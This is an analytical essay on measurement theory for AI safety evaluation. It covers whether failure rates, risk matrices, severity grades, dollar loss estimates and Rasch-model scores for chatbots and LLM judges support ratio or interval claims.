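The claim that B is twice as risky as A is meaningful only if risk is measured on a ratio scale. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Ratios between risk scores are just as arbitrary if the score's zero is arbitrary, however precise the score is.

### From failures to risk

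A chatbot's failure rate measures the share of test requests on which it fails, and it does so on a ratio scale. Zero means no failures, and 2% is twice 1% whether the rates are written as percentages, fractions or failures per thousand. If chatbot A fails on 2% of requests and chatbot B on 3%, B's failure rate is 1.5 times A's. Their refusal rates are 98% and 97%, a ratio of about 1.01. The ratio changes because converting failures to refusals replaces x with 1 − x, so zero now means that the chatbot fails on every request. The difference between the chatbots is one percentage point on either measure.

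The failure rate can also be a ratio scale for risk, depending on how people use the chatbot. It is one if each person asks once, the test contains the same mix of requests as the public sends, and a harmful answer does the same harm on average whichever chatbot gives it. The expected harm is then the number of harmful requests times the failure rate times the average harm per harmful answer. Halving the failure rate halves the expected harm, so "1.5 times as risky" is justified.

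If each chatbot also does a fixed amount of harm that the test doesn't cover, such as by giving bad medical advice, a failure rate of zero no longer means zero risk, and the ratio of failure rates doesn't determine the ratio of risks. Equal falls in the failure rate still bring equal falls in harm, so the failure rate is an interval scale for risk.

When attackers can try repeatedly, equal differences in failure rate no longer correspond to equal differences in risk. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, a failure rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, 2% gives 87% and 3% gives 95%. The step from 1% to 2% adds 23 percentage points, and the step from 2% to 3% adds fewer than 9. Against these attackers the failure rate is only an ordinal scale for risk, though anyone who knows the number of attempts can calculate the chance of success and use that instead.

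### Which of two improvements is larger

Suppose one developer cuts a chatbot's failure rate from 50% to 40% and another cuts a different chatbot's from 2% to 1%. In percentage points, the first improvement is ten times as large as the second. But many statistical models use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. The odds of failure fall by a third in the first case (from 1 to 0.67) and by about half in the second (from 0.0204 to 0.0101), so the second improvement is larger in log-odds.

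| Scale | Fall from 50% to 40% | Fall from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10 points | 1 point |
| Log-odds of failure | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Chance of success in 100 independent attempts | Almost 0 | 23 points |

Log-odds are an increasing function of the failure rate, so both scales always rank two chatbots the same way. They disagree about distances, and mathematics alone can't say which is right. If a million people each send one harmful request, the first improvement prevents 100,000 harmful answers and the second 10,000. If the concern is a few attackers who keep trying, the first improvement is worth almost nothing. Log-odds suit a developer who wants to compare safety techniques that each multiply the odds of failure by a roughly constant factor. (They can't represent a chatbot that never fails, because the logarithm of zero is not a finite number.)

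Averaging failure rates can rank two systems differently from averaging their log-odds. For example, suppose chatbot A fails on 40% of fraud requests and 2% of weapons requests, while chatbot B fails on 30% and 10%. Their average failure rates are 21% and 20%, so B looks slightly safer. Their average log-odds are −2.15 and −1.52, equivalent to failure rates of about 10% and 18%, so A looks much safer.

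Search engine researchers had the same problem with a technique called blind feedback, which improved results according to the arithmetic mean of one metric and worsened them according to the geometric mean. Ferrante and colleagues quote Stephen Robertson's response. If there is a reason to think that equal differences in one version of a metric are equal in reality, that version has a better claim than the others. If there is no such reason for any version, all are equally valid, and where they disagree they measure different things. Robertson also suggested that a conclusion is more robust if it stays the same under different transformations of the metric. AI testers can easily follow this advice by averaging both the failure rates and the log-odds and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) likewise asks whether safety benchmarks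 state what real-world quantity they measure and whether differences in score can be interpreted across models, benchmarks or time.

### The dispute over search metrics

The fullest test of these ideas on real metrics comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. Its metrics score a list of search results, and researchers average the scores over many queries. The formulas are simple enough that one can write down every possible score for a short list.

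One such metric, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or 0 if there is none. Moving that result from first to second place lowers the score as much as moving it from second place out of the results entirely. Ferrante and colleagues hold that an interval scale needs equally spaced values, which rules out reciprocal rank (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) and most popular search metrics. In their example, system A puts the first relevant result at positions 1 and 4 on two queries, and system B puts it at position 2 on both. A has the better average reciprocal rank, 0.625 compared with 0.5, but the worse average position, 2.5 compared with 2.

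Their repair keeps each metric's order but makes the gaps between its values equal. For lists of a given length, they work out every value the metric can take, sort the values, and replace each with its place in the sequence. For example, there are 16 possible lists of four results if each result is either relevant or not. Discounted cumulative gain, a metric that gives less credit to relevant results further down, assigns 12 different values to those lists, and the repair replaces these with the whole numbers from 1 to 12. When the researchers applied the repair to data from three large evaluation campaigns, it changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. The spacing can therefore matter in practice, though this result doesn't establish which spacing is right.

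Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, rejects the requirement of equal spacing. He imagines a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The gaps are unequal, but nobody would object to saying that ten professors who together earn $8,250 a week earn $825 on average. He argues that each number instead needs an external reason. For example, reciprocal rank would be an interval scale for the value of a page to users if a market study found that those users would pay 1 cent for a page with the first relevant result at the top, half a cent if it came second and a third of a cent if it came third.

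Moffat is equally sceptical of the repair, which for reciprocal rank means using the position itself. It treats a drop from position 1 to 2 and a drop from 99 to 100 as equally bad, and he doubts that any user would agree. If the original numbers did reflect usefulness, spacing them evenly would distort them.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, answer that equal spacing follows from the formal definition of an interval scale. One of its axioms, the solvability condition, requires that if one gap is at least as large as another, some object marks off the smaller gap inside the larger one. For reciprocal rank, the gap between 1/2 and 1/3 is 1/6. Marking it off below 1, inside the larger gap between 1 and 1/2, would need a list with the value 5/6, which no list has. They add that Moffat uses "meaningful" in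 its everyday sense, whereas the technical term refers to statements whose truth doesn't change when the numbers are re-coded, and a good reason for choosing some numbers doesn't guarantee that.

The point about the word is fair. But they also conclude that the professors' salaries are not an interval scale and cannot properly be averaged, which is hard to accept. Comparing the average salaries at two universities would give the same result in dollars or euros. The solvability condition fails only when applied to the four ranks. It holds for money, because a salary of $900 is possible even if no professor earns it. Their own rejoinder defends another metric with a similar argument, that a ruler does not have uneven gaps just because some of its marks match no tree in the area.

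So Moffat seems right that the spacing of attainable values doesn't determine whether a metric is an interval scale. But his alternative requires evidence about how much users value each kind of page, which his imaginary market study can't provide. He claims that all search metrics can count as interval scales, but this holds only for the metrics and users for which someone has that evidence.

The two sides also disagree about averaging over queries. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, can only be 0 or 1 when one relevant document exists, but it can be 0, 1/2 or 1 when there are two. Ferrante and colleagues regard these as different scales and the average as a mixture of them. By similar reasoning, a tester shouldn't average failure rates from a test with 100 requests and one with 150. Moffat replies that all the values lie on the same number line. For failure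 rates that is surely enough, since a share of one half means the same on a long test as on a short one. (Whether the two tests deserve equal weight is another matter.)

*An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (Giner, 2023) takes no side and works out what the representational view implies when a metric's own values are the only information available. Every metric is then an ordinal scale, because it preserves the order it creates. It is an interval scale only if its attainable values are equally spaced. It is a ratio scale only if someone specifies an operation for combining search results, like laying rods end to end when measuring length. Giner's list of interval scales includes the miss rate, which is the same measure as the chatbots' failure rate.

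Equal spacing between a metric's scores is not enough to make it an interval scale for risk. The hibiscus count also rises in equal steps, so the same reasoning would classify it as an interval scale, though it has nothing to do with safety. The failure rate still rises in equal steps when persistent attackers make it only ordinal for risk. A claim about how much safer a chatbot has become therefore needs evidence about harm.

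### Numbers that do not remember

Thomas (2019), in *Mathematization, Not Measurement*, objects to Stevens's definition of measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events by a rule. Stevens adopted it so that psychologists could apply mathematics to data that were often ordinal. Under this definition, every AI risk metric measures something, whatever rule produces its numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues take a stricter view and argue that examining an object and producing a number isn't enough for a meaningful comparison. They give the example of children who take a well-validated intelligence test in a language that some of them don't speak.

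Other critics find his rules about statistics too strict. In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord told a story in which a statistician averages the numbers on football players' shirts, even though they are nominal labels. The statistician defends himself by saying that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The average is useful because it helps show whether someone has tampered with the machine that hands out the numbers.

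Forty years later, Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that designers of statistical software had revived the typology without answering such criticisms and had ignored decades of progress in data analysis. Ferrante and colleagues summarise Velleman and Wilkinson's position as allowing any operation once the data are numbers.

The best-known reply to Lord's story comes from Scholten and Borsboom, whose analysis Ferrante and colleagues recount in their response to Moffat. Scholten and Borsboom argue that the statistician's averages describe the machine's bias rather than the players, and they show that an interval scale exists for that bias. The story is therefore consistent with Stevens's rules.

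In 1965, Ernest Adams and colleagues gave a more general answer that doesn't forbid any operations. They argued that a statistic is appropriate or inappropriate only in relation to the statement someone bases on it. A tester can average ordinal grades and truthfully report that "the average of these codes is 2.4", but it would be a mistake to conclude that one system is safer than another when an equally legitimate coding would reverse the result. Similarly, Jeff Sauro and James Lewis, who side with Lord on ordinal data, allow researchers to run the usual significance tests on them but not to claim that one effect is twice as large as another. On this view, Lord was right that software can't determine from a column of numbers which calculations are legitimate, but the tester must still say what the numbers stand for.

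### A measurement theory for AI

Perrier proposes that AI testers declare four things whenever they claim to have measured something: the objects and the relations observed among them, the number system, the mapping from the objects and relations to the numbers, and the transformations that leave the information unchanged.

| Part of the declaration | Share of failures on the test | Risk to the public |
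|---|---|---|
| Objects and relations | Chatbots, ordered by how many of the 1,000 requests they fail on | Chatbots, ordered by expected harm, which the test does not observe |
| Number system | Shares from 0 to 1 | Amounts of harm from 0 upwards |
| Mapping | Failures divided by 1,000 | Not established; the share of failures stands in for it |
| Permissible transformations | Changes of unit | Depend on who asks, how often, and what else can go wrong |

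Readers of the usual one-line safety score would need to know that the right column is harder to fill in than the left. Perrier hopes that explicit scale types will let AI testers borrow methods from reliability engineering and quantitative risk analysis, whose formulas assume variables of a known type.

The paper outlines a programme and doesn't prove a representation theorem for any property of AI systems. Perrier lists several obstacles: there may be no single order of systems to represent, systems can change while someone is measuring them, a result from one setting may not carry over to another, and outsiders often see only a commercial model's outputs. Physical quantities such as energy use pose few of these problems. For behaviour such as scheming, Perrier expects to rely on statistical methods from psychology, which infer a hidden trait from many responses.

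Additive conjoint measurement, a technique that Perrier mentions, could in principle produce an interval scale from comparisons of order alone. It requires two factors that jointly affect a result. Suppose that testers try a mild and a strong attack on three chatbots, P, Q and R. Q fails under the mild attack exactly as often as P does under the strong one, and R fails under the mild attack exactly as often as Q does under the strong one. If the effects of chatbot and attack add up on some scale, the steps from P to Q and from Q to R both equal the step from the mild attack to the strong one, so they equal each other. This conclusion holds whether the testers record failure rates or log-odds, because it depends only on which rates are equal.

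Testers can check the assumption that the effects add up, partly by seeing whether the chatbots rank in the same order under every attack. If P resists the mild attack better than Q but the strong attack worse, no additive scale can represent both results. Real models may well fail this check, since they often swap places when testers change only the language.

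## Severity ratings, risk matrices and expected harm

A plain count of harmful answers gives a shoplifting tip the same weight as a recipe for a nerve agent. To correct this, testers can grade each harmful answer by severity, say from level 1 (mild) to level 3 (severe). Suppose chatbot A gives 20 harmful answers, all at level 2, and chatbot B gives 30, with 20 at level 1 and 10 at level 3. If harmless replies count as zero, each chatbot's total score depends on the numbers the testers assign to the levels.

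| Codes for levels 1, 2 and 3 | A's total | B's total | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 20 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 50 | A |
| 1, 5, 6 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 20 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 80 | B |

Both codings preserve the order of the levels, which is the only information an ordinal scale contains, so the grades give no reason to prefer either total. With codes a, b and c, A's total is higher whenever b is greater than a + c/2. Whether that condition holds depends on how much harm an answer at each level does. If the three levels stood for damage of $100, $1,000 and $100,000, A's answers would cause $20,000 of damage and B's about $1 million.

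Averaging the grades of the harmful answers adds a second problem. With the codes 1, 2 and 3, A's average is 2 and B's is 1.67, so B looks safer even though its total is higher. B's developer could lower the average further by letting the chatbot give additional mildly harmful answers, so this metric isn't monotonic.

As with the wine classes, the order of the levels would be enough to rank the chatbots if one did at least as well as the other at every threshold. Neither does, because B has more answers at level 3 (10 against none) and A has more at level 2 or above (20 against 10). Testers should therefore publish the counts at each level, and include the total only if they can defend the codes.

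### Multiplying grades

Because risk combines probability with severity, assessors often grade both and multiply the grades. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study in health care, calculates its risk levels this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. The grades usually come from judgement. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which rates the ways a benchmark can fail, assessors choose a likelihood score based on the available evidence and their own experience.

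Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity". Replacing them with 3 and 1 makes the multiplication look legitimate, but the product still has no defined meaning. Krisper also objects to including detectability, as engineers do in a method called failure mode and effects analysis, because detecting a hazard doesn't make it less severe. (It can reduce the risk if someone then prevents the harm.)

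Suppose that hazard X has likelihood 1 and severity 5 on five-level scales, and hazard Y has likelihood 2 and severity 3. The products are 5 and 6, so Y looks riskier. Numbering the levels in the opposite direction, so that 1 is the worst, reverses this ranking. X's product is still 5, but Y's becomes 4 × 3 = 12, and a low product now means a high risk. Both conventions are in use. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of work by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, reports that five of 30 petroleum-industry papers numbered their levels downwards.

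Adding grades makes sense if each level represents ten times the amount of the level below. The grades are then exponents, and adding them multiplies the underlying amounts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces an International Maritime Organization index that works this way. On such a scale, X has a sum of 6 and Y a sum of 5, so X is ten times the larger risk, but multiplying the grades would rank Y higher.

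### How a matrix can reverse two risks

A risk matrix is a table with levels of likelihood on one axis and levels of severity on the other. Each cell has a label such as low, medium or high, often with a traffic-light colour. An assessor lists the hazards, grades each one on both axes, reads its label from the matching cell and deals with the high ones first. The EU's Code of Practice accepts a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high" as a risk estimate, and such a pair identifies a cell in a matrix.

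Krisper retells an example by Anthony Cox that uses a matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as "frequent". The matrix rates the first leak a medium risk because each spill is negligible in severity, and the second a high risk because each spill is at least marginal. But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix fails because its top frequency level has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week get the same frequency rating as one.

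Krisper calls this risk inversion and gives a second example, in which each score is impact multiplied by frequency. A car leaks half a litre of oil a week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car gets medium impact (2) and high frequency (3), for a score of 6. The plane gets very high impact (4) and low frequency (1), for a score of 4, even though it leaks nearly eight times as much oil a year (200 litres against 26). Krisper puts the car's yearly leakage at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week comes to 26. The inversion depends on rounding "twice a year" to yearly. Rounding it to monthly would give the plane a score of 8, higher than the car's.

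Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that such errors are common. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than guessing. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.4 is low on both axes, so it is labelled low, and its risk is 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.1 is labelled medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every hazard labelled medium has a smaller risk than every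 hazard labelled low.

Cox also worked out the conditions for a consistent matrix. In Krisper's summary, every hazard in the top class must be a larger risk than every hazard in the bottom class, no small change may move a hazard straight from bottom to top, and hazards in the same class should carry about the same risk. With three equal levels on each axis and three classes, only one labelling of the cells meets these conditions. Even in that matrix, low cells contain risks of up to 0.33 and medium cells contain risks as low as 0.11, so it reliably separates only high from low.

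### Matrices as rough triage

Defenders of matrices reply that separating high from low is all they need. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that a matrix provides relative priorities and was never meant to be precise. If a risk is among the top ten, it needs attention whether it is third or fourth. He adds that most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix in isolation. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise recommends the matrix as a "coarse sift" early in a project, and warns that it is not effective for understanding absolute risk. (Talbot promotes a risk-assessment platform that he helped to build, while Krisper's group was developing a quantitative alternative.)

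Arithmetic supports this defence under certain conditions. Suppose the levels on both axes rise by factors of ten. The risk within a single cell can then vary by a factor of 100, as the ministry notes. If a hazard's two grades add up to 5, its risk lies between 10⁵ and 10⁷ in suitable units. A sum of 6 gives a range of 10⁶ to 10⁸, which overlaps with the first, but a sum of 7 gives a risk of at least 10⁷. So if a full diagonal of medium cells separates the high cells from the low ones, no risk rated high is smaller than one rated low.

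This doesn't work if the top level is open-ended, as it was for the fuel leaks. In a matrix that JPT describes, every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic", including a loss of $50 billion. This is a particular problem for AI risks, because people most want to distinguish between the worst outcomes.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the defence on twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, the kind of negative correlation that Cox expected to cause trouble. Yet the matrix produced no reversals between classes. The two infections it labelled medium had risk values of 40 and 90, while the ten it labelled low ranged from 0.003 to 3. The researchers produced reversals only by adding invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. But the low class covered a thousandfold range, and with just two infections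 outside it there were few chances for a reversal. The test also used the same severity grades for the matrix and the risk values, so it couldn't detect a misjudged severity. The researchers would still use matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

The claim that matrices improve decisions or communication has less support. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices lead to better risk-management decisions. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* describes two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices did not always present risks better than text. Labels that increased geometrically helped people understand matrices with nonlinear scales.

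Triage also fails when someone can choose how to divide the hazards. A developer could list "helps with crime" as one hazard or as ten, one for each type of crime. If each of the ten is a tenth as likely as the whole, each drops one level on a likelihood scale with tenfold steps and may move from high to medium, although the total risk is the same. The ministry calls this "accident splitting". With a matrix, hazards are rated one at a time, and there is no rule for adding them up again.

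### Severity in 210 safety benchmarks

Most AI safety benchmarks avoid ordinal severity by leaving severity out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 of them and found that 166, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of those, 14 justify the levels, for example with earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason. (The reviewers treat their exact counts as indicative, since they coded the benchmarks by hand.)

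They also describe a chain of proxies between a safety score and harm. A benchmark's designers first replace "safety" with a set of scenarios or prompts, then replace behaviour in those scenarios with a number calculated from the model's replies. Each replacement can lose the connection to harm. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, its users don't necessarily encounter half as much harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to what happens to them. Also, 68% of the benchmarks test single exchanges, while people often use chatbots over many turns.

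One recommendation is to state whether severity levels represent equal steps, steps that multiply, or thresholds for catastrophe. The reviewers followed this in their own small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, where experts helped convert severity levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. With those values for levels 1 to 3, chatbot A's total would be 8 and chatbot B's 12. The values are still judgements, but they imply that one case at level 3 is as bad as ten at level 1, which other people can dispute.

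### Weighting failures by how often people ask

The review proposes two ways to get from a failure rate to a quantity with a true zero. The simpler one multiplies the failure rate by prevalence, the share of real queries that belong to the category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

If one message in 1,000 asks for help with a crime and chatbot A fails on 2% of such requests, about one message in 50,000 gets a harmful answer. This rate measures exposure on a ratio scale, so twice the rate means twice as many harmful answers.

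The reviewers apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. They take refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the inputs printed beside them.

| Category | Printed refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Result from the printed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
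| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The main table probably swaps values between the violence and sexual content rows. The review's appendix gives refusal rates of 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content. With those rates, the formula gives 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, but the main table prints these results in the opposite rows. With either set of refusal rates, the formula gives harmful answers about sexual content as six to ten times as frequent as those about violence, while the main table lists those about violence as about ten times as frequent.

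The reviewers write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but not for totals across categories. Across the four categories in the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. But the calibrated frequencies add up to about 20 harmful answers per 1,000 queries for Opus and 14 for Llama, because Opus refused less often than Llama on sexual content, by far the most common category. These totals again treat all harmful answers as equally harmful. If answers about violence were more than about 24 times as harmful as the others, Opus would rank as safer.

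The formula also assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as on the benchmark's requests in the same category, although real ones may be milder or harder to recognise. AIR 2024 gives ambiguous replies a middle score that isn't a refusal, so the formula counts them as failures.

### Expected loss in dollars

The review's other method includes severity by estimating a yearly loss in money. Its example is the cost of copyright lawsuits to a platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo and has 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries a day.

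1. The platform receives about 3.65 million queries a year.
2. About 1% of WildChat conversations contain a known jailbreak pattern, which gives 36,500 relevant queries.
3. The model's failure rate on copyright requests with jailbreaks is 0.6%, so about 219 of those queries succeed.
4. American courts receive 3,944 new copyright cases a year, compared with roughly 2 million takedown notices, a ratio of about 0.2%. This gives 0.44 lawsuits a year.
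5. At $31,591 per case, the expected loss is about $13,800 a year, which the reviewers round to $10,000.

Dollars have a true zero, and people can add them across hazards or compare them with the cost of a safeguard. But the example shows that a chain of plausible numbers can easily lead to an improbable result. With a million daily users, the same steps give 438 lawsuits a year, about 11% of all copyright cases filed in the United States. One reason is that step 2 treats every jailbreak as an attempt to infringe copyright, which the reviewers acknowledge is probably an overestimate. Another is that takedown notices concern material that a rights holder has already noticed, whereas most chatbot replies are private.

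The figure of $31,591 errs in the opposite direction because it is the geometric mean of the awards, which gives little weight to the few very large ones. An expected loss requires the arithmetic mean. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that the review reports, the arithmetic mean is about 13 times as high, at roughly $400,000, and the expected loss rises to nearly $180,000 a year.

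Even a correct figure would measure the company's liability, which can differ greatly from harm to the public. For example, a chatbot that helped thousands of people commit fraud would score zero if nobody sued.

### How much precision survives

Suppose the platform knows its number of queries and its failure rate exactly, but knows each of the other three inputs only to within a factor of ten in either direction (a 95% range). If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √3, or about 1.7 powers of ten. This is a factor of 54 in either direction, so the range around the $13,800 estimate runs from about $260 to $750,000. Measuring the failure rate more precisely would not narrow it.

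Chatbots can still be compared despite this uncertainty. If chatbots A and B serve the same users and a harmful answer costs the same on average whichever chatbot gives it, the uncertain inputs cancel and B's expected loss is 1.5 times A's. If the answers differ in severity, as in the graded example, the ratio also depends on the dollar amounts. At $100, $1,000 and $100,000 for the three levels, B's expected loss is about 50 times A's. The uncertain inputs also matter when comparing different hazards or platforms, or setting a limit in dollars.

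The number of users can also dominate the result. In the benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts. The reviewers estimated 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that its platform reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude's reaches 3%. Per interaction, the estimated harm was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.34 compared with 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per interaction, though a public health agency might want the total.

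Some safety researchers reject such calculations for AI. The review cites Roel Dobbe, who argues that AI failures arise from interactions between people, organisations and software, so estimates built from separate probabilities may give false assurance. The reviewers reply that this is equally true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers still use rough estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. This is a reasonable defence of rough estimates, but it doesn't justify treating the dollar figure as a forecast.

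At this level of precision, an expected loss is close to a well-designed risk matrix. With its factors rounded to powers of ten, the copyright estimate is found by adding the exponents −2, −2, −3, 6.5 and 4.5 to get 4, just as the maritime index is found by adding a frequency grade to a severity grade. Each exponent stands for an amount that someone can check and correct, unlike the codes 1, 2 and 3 for the chatbots' answers.

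## Scales estimated from test results: judge ratings, Elo, capability indexes and time horizons

Testers who grade answers by severity choose the distances between the levels themselves. A latent-trait model instead estimates distances from the test results. It assumes that every system has some amount of an unobserved trait, such as resistance to harmful requests, and finds the amounts that best explain which systems failed on which requests. If its assumptions hold, a list of right and wrong answers can yield an interval scale.

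### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest model of this kind in 1960. It gives each system a number θ for its resistance and each request a number δ for how hard the request is to refuse. The probability of a refusal is

P(refusal) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

so the log-odds of refusal are simply θ − δ. The unit is a logit, here meaning one step in log-odds. Suppose one chatbot has a resistance of 4 and another a resistance of 3.

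| | Blunt request (δ = 0) | Disguised request (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at θ = 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Failure rate at θ = 3 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| Gap in failure rate | 2.9 points | 15.0 points |
| Ratio of the odds of failing | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The gap in percentage points depends on which requests the testers picked, but the ratio of the odds is e (about 2.7) on every request. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) call this property invariance in *Rating the Raters*.

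The model assumes that a single trait explains all the failures, and that for given values of θ and δ one failure doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that every request separates resistant chatbots from weak ones equally sharply. Under these assumptions, a chatbot's total number of refusals on a common set of requests contains all the information the results provide about its θ. But estimating the difficulty of 1,000 requests takes results from many more than two chatbots.

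Adding 10 to every θ and every δ leaves all the predictions unchanged, because only the difference θ − δ enters the formula. The unit is also a convention, since halving all the numbers and writing 2(θ − δ) in the formula gives the same probabilities. The scores therefore form an interval scale, with an arbitrary origin and unit, so a resistance of 4 is not twice a resistance of 2.

### Testing the fit

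Testers find misfit by comparing each result with its prediction. They score a refusal as 1 and a failure as 0, subtract the predicted probability p, square the difference and divide it by p(1 − p). If the model is right, these values average about 1. When the chatbot with a resistance of 4 fails on the blunt request, the value is 0.982/0.018, or about 55, so one such failure in 100 replies raises the average by more than 0.5. A high average can mean that a chatbot has memorized the hard requests, or that some requests test a different trait.

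Another check is whether the distance between two chatbots stays the same across kinds of request. Chatbot A gave 5 harmful answers about weapons and 15 about fraud, and chatbot B gave 2 and 28. If the test had 500 requests of each kind, A was worse than B by 0.9 logits on weapons and better by 0.7 on fraud. With so few failures, this pattern could be due to chance. If it also appeared on ten times as many requests, no single resistance score could describe both chatbots.

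Sachdeva and Boudol explain that in the Rasch tradition, testers keep the model fixed and treat poor fit as a reason to re-examine the items, the raters or the construct. Many other testers would instead add parameters, such as a separate slope for each request.

### Michell's objection

A good fit doesn't prove that resistance is a quantity. The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that psychologists tend to assume that the attributes they study are quantities, instead of testing this as an empirical hypothesis.

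Rasch's formula can also be written with a = e^θ and d = e^δ, which makes the probability of refusal a/(a + d). This version makes exactly the same predictions, so it fits any data equally well. But three chatbots with equally spaced resistances of 4, 3 and 2 score about 55, 20 and 7 on the new scale, so we can't tell from the data which spacing is right for the trait.

Michell also pointed out that, paradoxically, a less precise test seems to provide a more informative type of scale. In a test without noise, every chatbot would refuse all requests up to some difficulty and fail on all harder ones. The results would rank the chatbots but would not show how far apart they are. The Rasch model estimates those distances from exceptions to this pattern.

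Supporters of the model reply that it is a probabilistic form of additive conjoint measurement, and that data could easily have failed to fit it. Both points are true, and they give a difference in logits a definite meaning for behaviour on the test, where one logit multiplies the odds of failing by 2.7. Michell's objection still applies to the stronger claim that one update improved a chatbot's safety twice as much as another did.

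### Language models as judges

Judges who rate replies from, say, 1 to 5 produce ordinal data, and some judges are stricter than others. The many-facet Rasch model handles both. Let p_k be the probability that a judge gives a reply level k for harmfulness. Then

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

where θ is the chatbot's tendency to give harmful replies, δ is the difficulty of getting one with this request, and α is the judge's reluctance to give high ratings, which the literature calls severity. The threshold τ_k applies to the step from level k − 1 to level k. A judge whose α is 0.7 higher has half the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels. Because strictness has its own term, testers can compare a chatbot that faced a lenient judge with one that faced a strict judge, provided that the two judges also rated some of the same replies.

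The thresholds replace the arbitrary codes 1, 2 and 3 with estimated distances. But these distances reflect how judges use the levels, not how much damage an answer at each level would do.

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to hate speech. They used a dataset in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated up to 5,990 of the comments, and the researchers estimated one scale from the human ratings and another from the models'. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. (Only differences between questions are comparable, because each scale has its own origin.)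 A tester could therefore use the models to rank comments, but not to measure how much more hateful one comment is than another on the human scale.

For the same three questions, the thresholds between the models' five answer levels were out of order, which suggests that the levels didn't work as steps on one scale. The models still agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the violence question (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So agreement between judges is weak evidence that their rating scale works.

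A single strictness term per judge may not be enough either. All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human, but by an amount that depended on the group a comment targeted, and 82 of 126 combinations of model and group deviated significantly. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly stricter. For one of them, the odds of choosing the lower of two neighbouring levels rose by a factor of 1.84, whereas chatbot B's odds of failing are only 1.5 times chatbot A's.

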